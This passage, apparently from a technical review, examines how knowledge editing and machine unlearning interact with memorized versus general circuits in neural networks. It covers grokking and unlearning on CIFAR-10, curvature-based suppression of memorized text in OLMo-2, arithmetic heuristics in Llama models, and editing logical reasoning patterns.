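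In the study by He and colleagues, new facts worked at once in the first step, while most of Niu's overwritten facts did not, even though both studies used networks that reuse their layers. Besides competition from the old answer, the editing method may help explain the difference. He and colleagues trained the networks on the new facts, whereas Niu changed a few columns of one matrix, which may have altered the direct answer without replacing the fact the circuit uses. Niu also searched less thoroughly for the right place to edit in the networks without a memory, so a better edit might spread further.

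### Updating a model that computes with its facts

In both lines of work, an update spreads when it changes a representation that later steps use. Kim and colleagues got the best results by editing layers 1 to 4, which come before the layers where the structure appeared most clearly (6 to 9). The memory in Niu's networks worked because both steps read from it. A general circuit can spread an update that a memorized list of answers would not, but only if the edit is at a point the circuit reads from.

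In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) shows that the same holds in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, the model could name the new country but usually couldn't name its head of state. It answered 30 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 54 percent when the same questions relied on its original facts. In the middle layers, the model's representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" often still resembled the old country more than the new one. When Shi replaced it with the model's usual representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. The model's step from country to head of state still worked, but it had been receiving the wrong input.

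Shi then added a training target that pulls the model's internal state towards its usual representation of the new country, and accuracy reached 71 percent. CaKE, which trains on practice puzzles, got 27 percent on these questions. According to Shi, CaKE improves accuracy only on questions whose final answer is the edited fact itself.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect updates to spread automatically. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) use the fact that a small change Δθ to the weights changes the score of a statement q by roughly

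Δs(q) ≈ φ_q · Δθ

where φ_q is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the score fastest. For every update that raises a statement to lower its negation equally, the two gradients have to point in opposite directions. In the language models that the researchers measured, they pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.85 where −1 would be ideal. For conclusions that depend on two facts at once, they prove that no arrangement of gradients can guarantee consistent updates. The proof concerns guarantees for every possible small update, so a well-chosen one can still spread correctly, as Shi's results show.

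The training task can matter as much as where the model is edited. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), researchers took a model with an internal map of cities and fine-tuned it to add new cities in "Atlantis". When part of the fine-tuning data came from tasks that clashed with the model's existing representations, the error in locating the new cities on the map was nearly ten times as large. The model learned about the new cities without placing them among the others, and it could not use them in other tasks.

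These experiments tested only updates that should change the answers to related questions, not exceptions to a two-step rule. An example of such an exception would be changing the answer to "When was Barack's wife born?" while keeping Michelle as his wife and 1964 as her year of birth. The general circuit has no separate entry for this question, just as a network that adds has none for 7 + 5, so the editor would have to add one.

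## Removing training data before and after grokking

Unlearning is the only kind of change that researchers have tested directly by applying the same methods to one network before and after grokking. Liang and Li, who presented their study at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, conclude that grokked networks are better at unlearning. Their results are good evidence that unlearning chosen images is more selective in image classifiers trained for much longer than usual. The results are weaker evidence about memorizing and general circuits, because the "pre-grokking" network in their main experiment had not yet memorized its training data.

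### The same images at two checkpoints

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Liang and Li trained a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, and a simpler convolutional network (CNN) with 1.2 million weights. They saved each network once when a developer would normally stop training and again after a late rise in test accuracy, typically around step 500,000.

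The forget set contained 15 or 50 percent of the training images in two classes. The retain set contained the other images in those classes and all the images in the remaining eight. If one of the two classes were cats, the network would have to forget particular photographs of cats and still recognize cats.

They compared five methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the loss on those images rises.
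- ∇τ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, mostly to those that matter for the forget set.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the rest will fade.

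The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in percent when the forget set was 15 percent of the two classes. "Early" and "late" are the two checkpoints.

| Method | Forget set, early | Forget set, late | Retain set, early | Retain set, late | Test images, early | Test images, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 100 | 79.3 | 100 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.6 | 70.9 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
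| ∇τ | 57.3 | 47.1 | 61.9 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.6 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 99.4 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| SCRUB | 85.4 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 89.7 | 73.1 | 81.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 90.1 | 30.4 | 87.9 | 32.2 | 70.7 |

With every method, the late network ended up with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on everything else. Its results also varied less across runs. Over three runs of gradient ascent, the standard deviation of forget-set accuracy was 15.9 points for the early network and 1.3 for the late one. The fine-tuning row is hard to interpret because training the early network on the retained images made it much less accurate on them and more accurate on the images it was supposed to forget.

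The late network started with higher accuracy, so comparing how much each network lost gives a different result. SCRUB lowered accuracy on the retain set by about 10 points for the late network and less than 1 for the early one. Gradient ascent lowered it by 19 and 4 points. On test images, though, the late network lost no more accuracy than the early one with any method.

In some comparisons, unlearning badly damaged both networks. When the forget set was half of the two classes, gradient ascent left the ResNet with 12 percent test accuracy at the early checkpoint and 16 percent at the late one, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The CNN did badly throughout. Its late version began with 100 percent accuracy on the retain set and kept between 17 and 29 percent after the three methods tried on it at the 15 percent level. SCRUB reduced the late version's forget-set accuracy to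 3.7 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the early version, but the late version had lost most of its ability to classify anything, so it hadn't forgotten selectively. Liang and Li also report that ∇τ needed 5 to 8 steps on the late CNN and 15 to 20 on the early one, but needing fewer steps is little advantage if the resulting network can't classify images well.

### How well a network should do on images it has forgotten

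Liang and Li treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but the ideal is the accuracy of a network retrained without that set. A retrained network would often still recognize a cat in a photograph it had never seen. Its accuracy on the forget set depends on how much the original network relied on having seen those images.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), measured this reliance with a memorization score for each training example i:

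mem(i) = P(correct if trained with i) − P(correct if trained without i)

A typical photograph scores near zero because the network classifies it correctly whether or not it trained on it. A mislabeled or very odd one can score near 1. The researchers built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images each, one with the lowest scores, one with scores near 0.5 and one with the highest. ResNets retrained without these sets correctly classified 99.7, 73.6 and 23.4 percent of the removed images, respectively. An unlearning method that drove accuracy on the removed images to zero would therefore be wrong for all three sets, and furthest off for the first.

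They therefore scored unlearning by its distance from retraining:

score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained network, so a perfect match scores 1. The original network, left unchanged, scored 0.988 on the least memorized images, 0.723 on the middle group and 0.231 on the most memorized. Gradient ascent scored 0.938, 0.738 and 0.325, so on the first group it was worse than leaving the network unchanged. SCRUB scored 0.988, 0.923 and 0.780. Methods that teach the network wrong labels for the forget set did not score lower as memorization increased. One of them, SalUn, scored 0.774 on the least memorized images and 0.886 on the most memorized, because it lowers accuracy sharply whether or not it should fall.

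In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues mixed 1,000 images from each group. The best combination left the least memorized images alone and used fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the most memorized. It scored 0.965, while the best single method applied to all 3,000 images scored 0.849.

In one sense, then, general circuits make unlearning easy. If a network handles an example with a procedure it would have learned without that example, removing the example should hardly change its behavior, so an unlearning method has little to change. A network that has grokked addition handles 7 + 5 this way.

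For CIFAR-10, Liang and Li give no retrained baseline. Test accuracy is a rough substitute, since a retrained network would not have seen the forget set either, although the two chosen classes may be easier or harder than average. By this standard, Fisher forgetting on the late ResNet is close to ideal, with 80.4 percent accuracy on the forget set, 80.9 percent on test images and 99.4 percent on the retain set. SCRUB also brings forget-set accuracy close to test accuracy. ∇τ lowers it to 47.1 percent, which looks like excessive damage, though it counts as a better result on Liang and Li's measure. The late checkpoint still has the advantage under the new standard, but the ranking of the methods changes.

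The paper does report retrained networks for two other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a 100-class part of ImageNet. With 15 percent of the training data removed, the retrained networks classified 84.0 percent of the forget set correctly on SVHN and 68.4 percent on ImageNet, close to their test accuracy of 84.6 and 68.5 percent. After gradient ascent on SVHN, forget-set accuracy was 11.8 percent in the early network and 6.4 percent in the late one. Accuracy on other images fell below 30 percent in the early network and to 48 percent in the late one. Putting these figures into the 2024 formula gives scores of 0.05 for the early network and 0.09 for the late one, while the late network scores 0.67 with no unlearning. The baseline is imperfect, because the retrained SVHN network fitted only 87 percent of its own training data, while the original fitted all of it. Still, the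 late network's advantage here is mostly that it was less damaged.

### What the early network had learned

Unlike the networks in Power and colleagues' experiments, the early ResNet had not fitted its training data before the late jump. It classified 79 percent of its retain set and 74 percent of test images correctly, so it had learned a fairly general classifier and memorized little. The late ResNet classified 100 percent and 81 percent correctly, which widened the gap between training and test accuracy from about 6 points to 19. By this simple measure, the late network relied more on memorization than the early one.

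The SVHN comparison has a different weakness. The early network had fitted the retain set completely, but it already classified 89.6 percent of test images correctly, compared with 92.8 percent for the late network. That gain of about 3 points is much smaller than the jump in test accuracy on modular addition.

Two other results connect the improvement more closely to grokking. Liang and Li ran gradient ascent on ResNet checkpoints from throughout training. Before the late jump in test accuracy, longer training made unlearning harder, and accuracy on the forget set stayed close to accuracy on the retain set. After the jump, forget-set accuracy fell well below retain-set accuracy and became stable. This pattern would be expected if grokking itself caused the improvement, though the result comes from one architecture and one method.

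They also trained a "spline-based" network on SVHN, which computes a linear function within each region of its input space. It fitted the training data, and its test accuracy was within 0.1 points of the late network's. Gradient ascent left it with about 15 percent accuracy on every kind of image, including the forget set, so the unlearning was not selective. High accuracy is evidently not enough to make unlearning easy. However, the two networks differ in more than one way, so the result doesn't identify what does make it easy.

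### Whether the general ability survives

One good test of general circuits would be to remove stored examples and check whether the ability built on them remains. The late ResNet gives some evidence that it does. Gradient ascent reduced its accuracy on the retain set from 100 to 81 percent but left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.4 percent. The model therefore classified the retained images only slightly better than images it had never seen. Its memory of particular images seems to have been more fragile than its general ability. Similarly, weight decay removed the false sums from Doshi and colleagues' networks before it removed the rule. The ResNet edit was hardly selective, though, since it was meant to preserve the model's memory of the retained images.

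Liang and Li don't report test accuracy by class, so it is unclear whether the network still recognized the two classes from which it had to forget images. These classes make up a fifth of the test set. ∇τ lowered the late network's overall test accuracy by 4.7 points, which could have been a small loss across all classes or a loss of about 24 points in those two.

Liang and Li also drew a forget set at random from all ten classes, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by damaging one class. They again tried to remove 15 percent. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set was 63.0 percent at the early checkpoint and 61.4 percent at the late one, a much smaller difference than before. The late network's accuracy on the retain set also fell to 67 percent. Much of the late network's advantage in the main experiment may therefore come from how well it separates classes, and less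 from how well it separates images within a class.

*Membership inference* tests removal without relying on accuracy alone. An attacker guesses from the network's outputs whether it trained on a given image, and Liang and Li treat a success rate of 50 percent, the same as chance, as ideal. After SCRUB removed half of the two classes, the attacker succeeded 84 percent of the time on the early ResNet and 68 percent on the late one. With gradient ascent and ∇τ, the early and late networks differed by at most 3 points. However, chance is not always the right target. An attack used by Zhao and colleagues labeled 99 percent of the least memorized images as training data in a network retrained without them, because those images closely resemble ones it had trained on.

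### Gradients that point the same way

Liang and Li explain their results by measuring how far the forget set and the retain set pull the weights in the same direction. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. A small step of gradient ascent changes the weights by η × g_f, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on each set then rises by

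forget set: η × ‖g_f‖²

retain set: η × ‖g_f‖ × ‖g_r‖ × similarity

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.999 at the early checkpoint to 0.426 at the late one in the ResNet, and from 0.990 to 0.521 in the CNN. If the ResNet's gradients are equally long, each unit of damage to the forget set initially brought 0.999 units of damage to the retain set at the early checkpoint and 0.426 at the late one.

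They interpret the change as a division of the network into modules. In their model, each example uses any given module with probability p, different modules have gradients at right angles, and the gradients of two examples that use the same module have similarity ρ. Two examples share a given module with probability p², while the squared length of each gradient is proportional to p, so the expected similarity is

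p²ρ / p = pρ

If ρ is 0.9, a similarity of about 0.45 implies that each example uses half the modules. This calculation assumes that modules exist, so it shows only that they could produce the measured values.

Similarity may have fallen for a simpler reason than a change of circuit. The early ResNet still misclassified a fifth of its retain set, so almost any image would push it towards classifying better in general. Once a network has fitted all its data, that common push is gone, and the remaining pushes could differ more between images. The paper also gives exactly the same values, 0.999 and 0.426, for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which makes it doubtful that both are separate measurements.

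The second piece of evidence is that the overlap score between the two sets' final-layer representations fell from 0.459 to 0.129. Liang and Li used centered kernel alignment, which is designed to compare two representations of the same examples. They compared different examples, so the score can depend on which image is paired with which. Flatter loss around the trained weights explains only part of the benefit, since networks trained specifically for flatness generally did worse than the late ones.

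Zhao and colleagues provide independent evidence that overlap matters. They built forget sets that overlapped to varying degrees with the retain set in the network's internal representations. Their entanglement score divides the spread within each set by the distance between the sets' centers. On CIFAR-10, as the score rose from 310 to 1,612, SCRUB's match to retraining fell from 0.944 to 0.920, while that of a method using random labels fell from 0.767 to 0.443. A likely reason for the larger drop is that giving one image a wrong label also changes the answers for its close neighbors.

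However, the average memorization score also rose, from 0.08 in the least entangled forget set to 0.39 in the most entangled. The score for leaving the network unchanged fell from 0.944 to 0.759, so part of the difficulty came from the images themselves rather than from their overlap with others.

### Facts that a language model learned early

Liang and Li also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, for 100 epochs on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The model as a whole did not grok, so they looked for "local grokking" in individual examples. They counted an example as locally grokked if its loss fell by less than 0.01 between epoch 20 and the end of training, and as ungrokked if the loss fell by more than 0.5.

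They then unlearned 50 to 200 grokked or ungrokked examples and measured *extraction strength*, the model's tendency to reproduce an answer when prompted. For sets of 50, gradient ascent reduced it from 0.597 to 0.344 for the grokked examples and to 0.518 for the ungrokked ones. The model also kept slightly more of its other knowledge after unlearning the grokked examples. The direction was the same for all six methods and all four set sizes, although RMU showed little difference.

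The result is consistent, but it isn't about grokking. The definition selects examples that the model learned early, whereas grokking is generalization that comes late. It also uses only the loss on training examples, which a model can lower by memorizing. An invented author's birthplace follows no rule, so a general circuit could do little beyond recognizing the same question in other words. Liang and Li argue that the early-learned examples weren't simply easy because their answers were slightly longer, at 157 characters on average compared with 150, but length is a weak indicator of how hard an answer is to learn.

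Learning speed may not predict much about how hard examples are to remove in general either. In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Pan, Ying and colleagues compared how fast networks learned individual examples with how many steps it took to remove their influence, using two sets of images and a set of film reviews. Across 60 runs, the rank correlation was weak and inconsistent, mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that the easiest examples to fit are often the hardest to delete. Correlations this close to zero support only the weaker claim that learning speed and removal time can't be inferred from each other.

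Pan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't involve grokking. They estimate how far the weights would move if each example were missing, and add a penalty during training when this differs too much between examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut unlearning time from 3.8 to 1.0 seconds, and accuracy stayed at about 93 percent. Liang and Li don't recommend training for grokking in practice, since it took five to six times as long as ordinary training.

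### How the wording of training data matters

A model can store a fact in a more or less general form even if no rule predicts it. It might reproduce the fact only in the wording it trained on, or in any wording. To vary this, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, using either one text per fact or three paraphrases. In wordings it had never seen, a Llama model with 7 billion weights gave the right completion an average probability of 0.47 after training on one text per fact and 0.68 after training on paraphrases.

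They then tried to remove 100 of the facts with gradient ascent or with a *task vector*. The second method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_unlearned = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ)

Increasing α strengthens the unlearning and reduces the model's knowledge of both the forgotten and the retained facts. The researchers summarize this trade-off in one score. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge decline at the same rate, and 1 would mean that only knowledge of the forgotten facts declines. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent with one text per forgotten fact and for task vectors with three texts per fact.

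| Training texts | Llama, gradient ascent | Llama, task vector | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrases of the forget set only | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrases of the retain set only | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrases of everything | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Passages mixing forgotten and retained facts | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
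| The same passages, forgetting everything about a person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Mixed passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Paraphrasing everything made unlearning slightly to moderately more selective, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better-organized knowledge. Paraphrasing only the forget set made those facts harder to remove, and paraphrasing only the retain set usually protected the facts that were meant to stay. This suggests that knowledge in a more general form may resist any change, whether or not it is wanted. Repetition could also explain the results, because the models saw three texts per paraphrased fact in every epoch instead of one.

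The form of the passages had a larger effect. When a single paragraph described a person's birthplace, job and relatives, using gradient ascent to remove only some of those facts made the Llama model lose the others about as fast. Splitting the same information into one sentence per fact restored most of the selectivity. Wu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on paraphrased biographies can lead a model to encode everything about a person in the representation of the name. A change aimed at one fact would then tend to affect the others, much as MEMIT edits affected answers to other questions about the same subject.

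## Which abilities of language models rest on shared weights

Liang and Li could compare an image classifier before and after a late jump in accuracy. Such a comparison is rarely possible with language models, because their abilities develop at different times and often gradually. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tracked arithmetic through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose intermediate versions are publicly available. The neurons that the finished model uses for arithmetic accumulated steadily between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the researchers found no sign that these neurons had replaced an earlier mechanism. To compare memorized and general computation in such a model, researchers have to tell the two apart within a single set of weights.

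In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's predictions across many different texts depend on each part of its weights. They then removed the parts that mattered least on average.

### Curvature for one text and for many

Suppose someone moves a trained model's weights a short distance in some direction, which can mean changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Near the end of training the loss is close to a low point, so it rises by roughly

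rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × distance²

where h is the *curvature* in that direction. If h is large, a small move does a lot of damage. If h is near zero, the direction is "flat" and the move hardly matters.

Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a slight disturbance is enough to break exact recall. Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one passage in a million depends on a certain direction, with a curvature of 1,000. The average curvature in that direction is 0.001. A direction that a fifth of all texts use, with a curvature of only 5, has an average of 1. Because different memorized passages depend on different directions, their curvature doesn't accumulate the way it does in directions that many texts share.

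The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix W separately. Let a be the list of numbers that enters the matrix for a given token, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that come out. K-FAC needs only two averages over many tokens:

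A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

A records which input patterns are common, much like the matrix C in ROME. G records which changes in the output affect the loss. Standard matrix algebra splits A into separate input patterns v₁, v₂, … with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and G into output patterns u₁, u₂, … with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. Each pairing of an output pattern with an input pattern gives one component of the matrix, which responds to v_j by producing u_i. Its estimated curvature is

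λ_i × μ_j

so a component ranks high if its input pattern is common and its output matters to the loss. The estimate treats these two properties as independent, which is only approximately true.

The researchers collected these averages from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They checked whether the ranking separates memorized passages from other text. At one layer, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26 percent more strongly. The model therefore uses the same components for both kinds of text, but in different proportions, so the ranking doesn't divide it into a memorizing part and a general part.

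### Removing the flat components

The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature and deletes the rest. It first works out how much of each component the matrix contains:

C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

It then adds components to a set S, starting with the highest λ_i × μ_j, until S accounts for a chosen share ρ of the total curvature. The new matrix is

W_edited = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, summed over the pairs (i, j) in S

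If S contained every pair, the result would be W again. In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 (out of 32) and set ρ to 60 percent. The calculation doesn't need a list of memorized texts, but they used one to choose the layers and ρ.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). BalancedSubnet learns which weights matter for a given set of memorized texts but not for other text, and sets them to zero. They trained it on 500 memorized passages, and the test used 500 others from the same source. The model was given 64 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 48 exactly. Another test used famous historical quotations with the last eight tokens removed. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

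| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Both methods suppressed the kind of passage that BalancedSubnet was trained on, but only the curvature edit also suppressed most of the quotations. After BalancedSubnet, the model often responded to the start of a memorized passage by repeating the word "measure", whereas after the curvature edit it usually continued with different but readable text. Both edits raised perplexity by about a fifth or more. In a version of the model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit raised it slightly more than BalancedSubnet did.

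A simpler edit deletes the smallest components of the matrix without measuring curvature. It did almost as well on the 7-billion-weight model, leaving 3.0 percent of the passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations. On the smaller model, it left 40 percent of the quotations, while the curvature edit left 28 percent. So curvature helps find narrowly used weights, but other methods can find them too.

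The edit also suppresses memorized text without fully erasing it. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

Merullo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on image classifiers, where they could choose what the model had to memorize. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10 percent of the images random labels. These false labels are exceptions to the model's general procedure for recognizing objects. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5 percent of the false labels, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the correct label for 66.5 percent of those images, up from 10.5 percent, although it was never trained on the correct labels for them. Accuracy on new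 images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

As in Doshi and colleagues' addition networks, the general procedure had evidently remained in the model, and it determined the outputs again once the exceptions were gone. The memorized and general directions separated more sharply in models trained with more weight decay. No one has tested whether an exception that an editor adds after training would lie in equally flat directions.

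### What the edit did to other abilities

The effect on the language model's other abilities varied widely. Merullo and colleagues report that accuracy on logical reasoning was 95 to 106 percent of its original level. It was 93 to 99 percent on "open-book" questions, where the prompt contains the answer, and 74 to 86 percent on "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer from its weights. On mathematics, it was 66 to 74 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the individual tests.

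| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia, with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

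In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the calculation but got the arithmetic wrong. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds. It fell by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities.

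BalancedSubnet preserved facts and arithmetic much better than the curvature edit, so suppressing recitation doesn't require damaging them. It did somewhat worse on average across 27 reasoning tests, and it left most of the quotations in place. The curvature edit removes everything that ordinary text rarely uses, including much that a developer would want to keep.

Low curvature is therefore a sign of rare use, not necessarily of memorization. Suppose a perfectly general addition circuit matters for one token in 10,000 and has a curvature of 100 when it does. Its average curvature is 0.01, much closer to that of the memorized passage in the earlier example than to that of the widely shared direction. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions behind arithmetic could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Logical reasoning may also have survived partly because the model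 does much of it outside the three edited layers.

The result is good evidence that one can remove narrowly used weights in bulk with little harm to logical reasoning. It provides much less evidence about how hard the shared weights are to change, because Merullo and colleagues didn't change them. High curvature does imply that a careless change to shared weights would harm predictions on many texts. But curvature only measures how much the loss rises, so one can't use it to distinguish a rule change meant to affect many cases from damage.

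The same measurements can also guide where to add new information. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on new facts but removes from every step the part that lies along high-curvature directions. In tests that included an 8-billion-weight Llama model, most edits succeeded and general abilities declined by less than 1 percent on average. The paper also proves that, within a single layer, the directions AlphaEdit may use are a subset of the low-curvature ones, so CrispEdit has more directions to use.

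This suggests that a model can learn many new facts without changing its most widely shared weights, much as an addition network can store an exception in spare neurons. The method is less suited to changing a rule that many texts depend on, because it blocks changes in the weight directions those texts share. A cleanup like that of Merullo and colleagues, which deletes flat components, might also remove the method's edits, though neither group tested this.

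### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why arithmetic, despite its exact rules, suffered more than factual recall. They found that Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models answer arithmetic questions with what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large number of simple rules that each apply to some of the cases.

When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, different neurons each add a little to the logit for the correct answer, 158, and together they raise it above the logits for other numbers. One of these neurons responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits for the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number.

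To test this account, the researchers identified the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation. They matched 91 percent of these to a simple rule, such as a range of results or a remainder after division. Removing every neuron for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent. The loss was only partial because neurons for other rules still favored the right answer. Removing 25 neurons per layer in Pythia, chosen using all the rules that applied to a problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

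These neurons fit neither kind of circuit. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes to thousands of problems, so it isn't a memorizing circuit. But no single neuron computes a difference, so the model subtracts using many partial rules that happen to agree. Even good accuracy on unseen problems would not show that a model uses one coherent procedure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kinds of model. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers below 100. All three models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that tracks its size. In GPT-J, attention moves these positions to the last token, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the position of the sum, and later blocks turn this into an answer.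 The researchers liken this process to the clock algorithm in small networks.

Their evidence that the model uses these representations is strong, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. When they replaced the activity of the important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real activity. They suggest the clock may be one of several methods the model uses together.

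Feucht and colleagues present the strongest evidence that language models use the same neurons for different tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the 28 neurons that also add months, weekdays and hours cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent. Removing all the other neurons in the same MLP block instead left accuracy at 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. But to change the model's answers by moving its position on these circles, the researchers had to make the signal about ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the model probably contribute too.

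The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in a Llama model that track a sum's last digit, tens digit or remainder after division, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such features. A neuron that responds whenever a sum is even is a crude rule by itself and also part of a calculation on a circle with period 2. Feucht and colleagues found that removing two such neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbors. The remaining disagreement is over how much of a model's arithmetic comes from coordinated groups like these and how much from unrelated rules.

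Both may be present in one model, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests for a similar ability, judging which of two measurements is larger. The evidence is also limited because most of these experiments use numbers short enough to be single tokens, so the model never has to carry a digit from one token to the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that carrying is essential to addition, and that it is therefore unclear whether the known circuits show how models add. Larger models, and models that write out their steps, may also work differently.

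Nobody in these studies tried to change a model's arithmetic permanently, but the two accounts imply different difficulties. If subtraction depends on thousands of partial rules, changing how a model subtracts would mean altering most of them consistently, and any that the edit missed would still support the old answers. Changing a single answer would be no easier than in a general circuit, because every neuron that supports 226 − 68 = 158 also supports other answers. A bag of heuristics could therefore be harder to edit than either a lookup table or a single general procedure. Changing subtraction without affecting addition might be easier, though, since about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation are not important for the others.

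If a compact shared module performs most of a computation, the best place for a limited rule change may be just outside it. Llama 3.1 8B often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal state into an ordinary addition problem, they found that it had computed the correct sum, such as 30, in 63 percent of the cases they tried. The error came later, when the model converted the sum into a month. An editor could try to change that conversion, but researchers do not yet know how it works.

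## Editing reasoning patterns in language models

Lei and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) tried to change how a language model draws logical conclusions, whereas the studies of arithmetic only mapped the computation. In their medical example, a model may have learned that a brain aneurysm shows up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, yet conclude from a scan without bleeding that there is no aneurysm, although there could still be swelling.

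Lei and colleagues took their questions from ContextHub, a dataset of logic problems. In one pattern, A or B implies C, C is false, and the question is whether B is true. In a version about landscapes, the premises are that uplift or erosion always produces steep mountains and that a certain area has none, and the question is whether erosion shaped the area. The model can answer "true", "false" or "neither". The dataset has 60 versions of each pattern, some about real subjects and some with meaningless strings in place of statements. Lei and colleagues used three levels of difficulty with 360, 600 and 2,880 questions, or 6, 10 and 48 patterns.

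### Correcting a pattern with one example

Each edit fine-tunes the model on a single question and its correct answer. If n_i questions share pattern i and the edit uses one of them, the two main measures are

generality = (other questions with pattern i answered correctly) / (n_i − 1)

locality = average, over every other pattern j, of (questions with pattern j answered correctly) / n_j

Lei and colleagues average both scores over all their edits, and they measure locality on a sample of questions to save time. Most of their locality scores are above 84 percent, but the unedited model answers at most 61 percent of questions correctly, so the scores evidently include only questions that the model got right before the edit.

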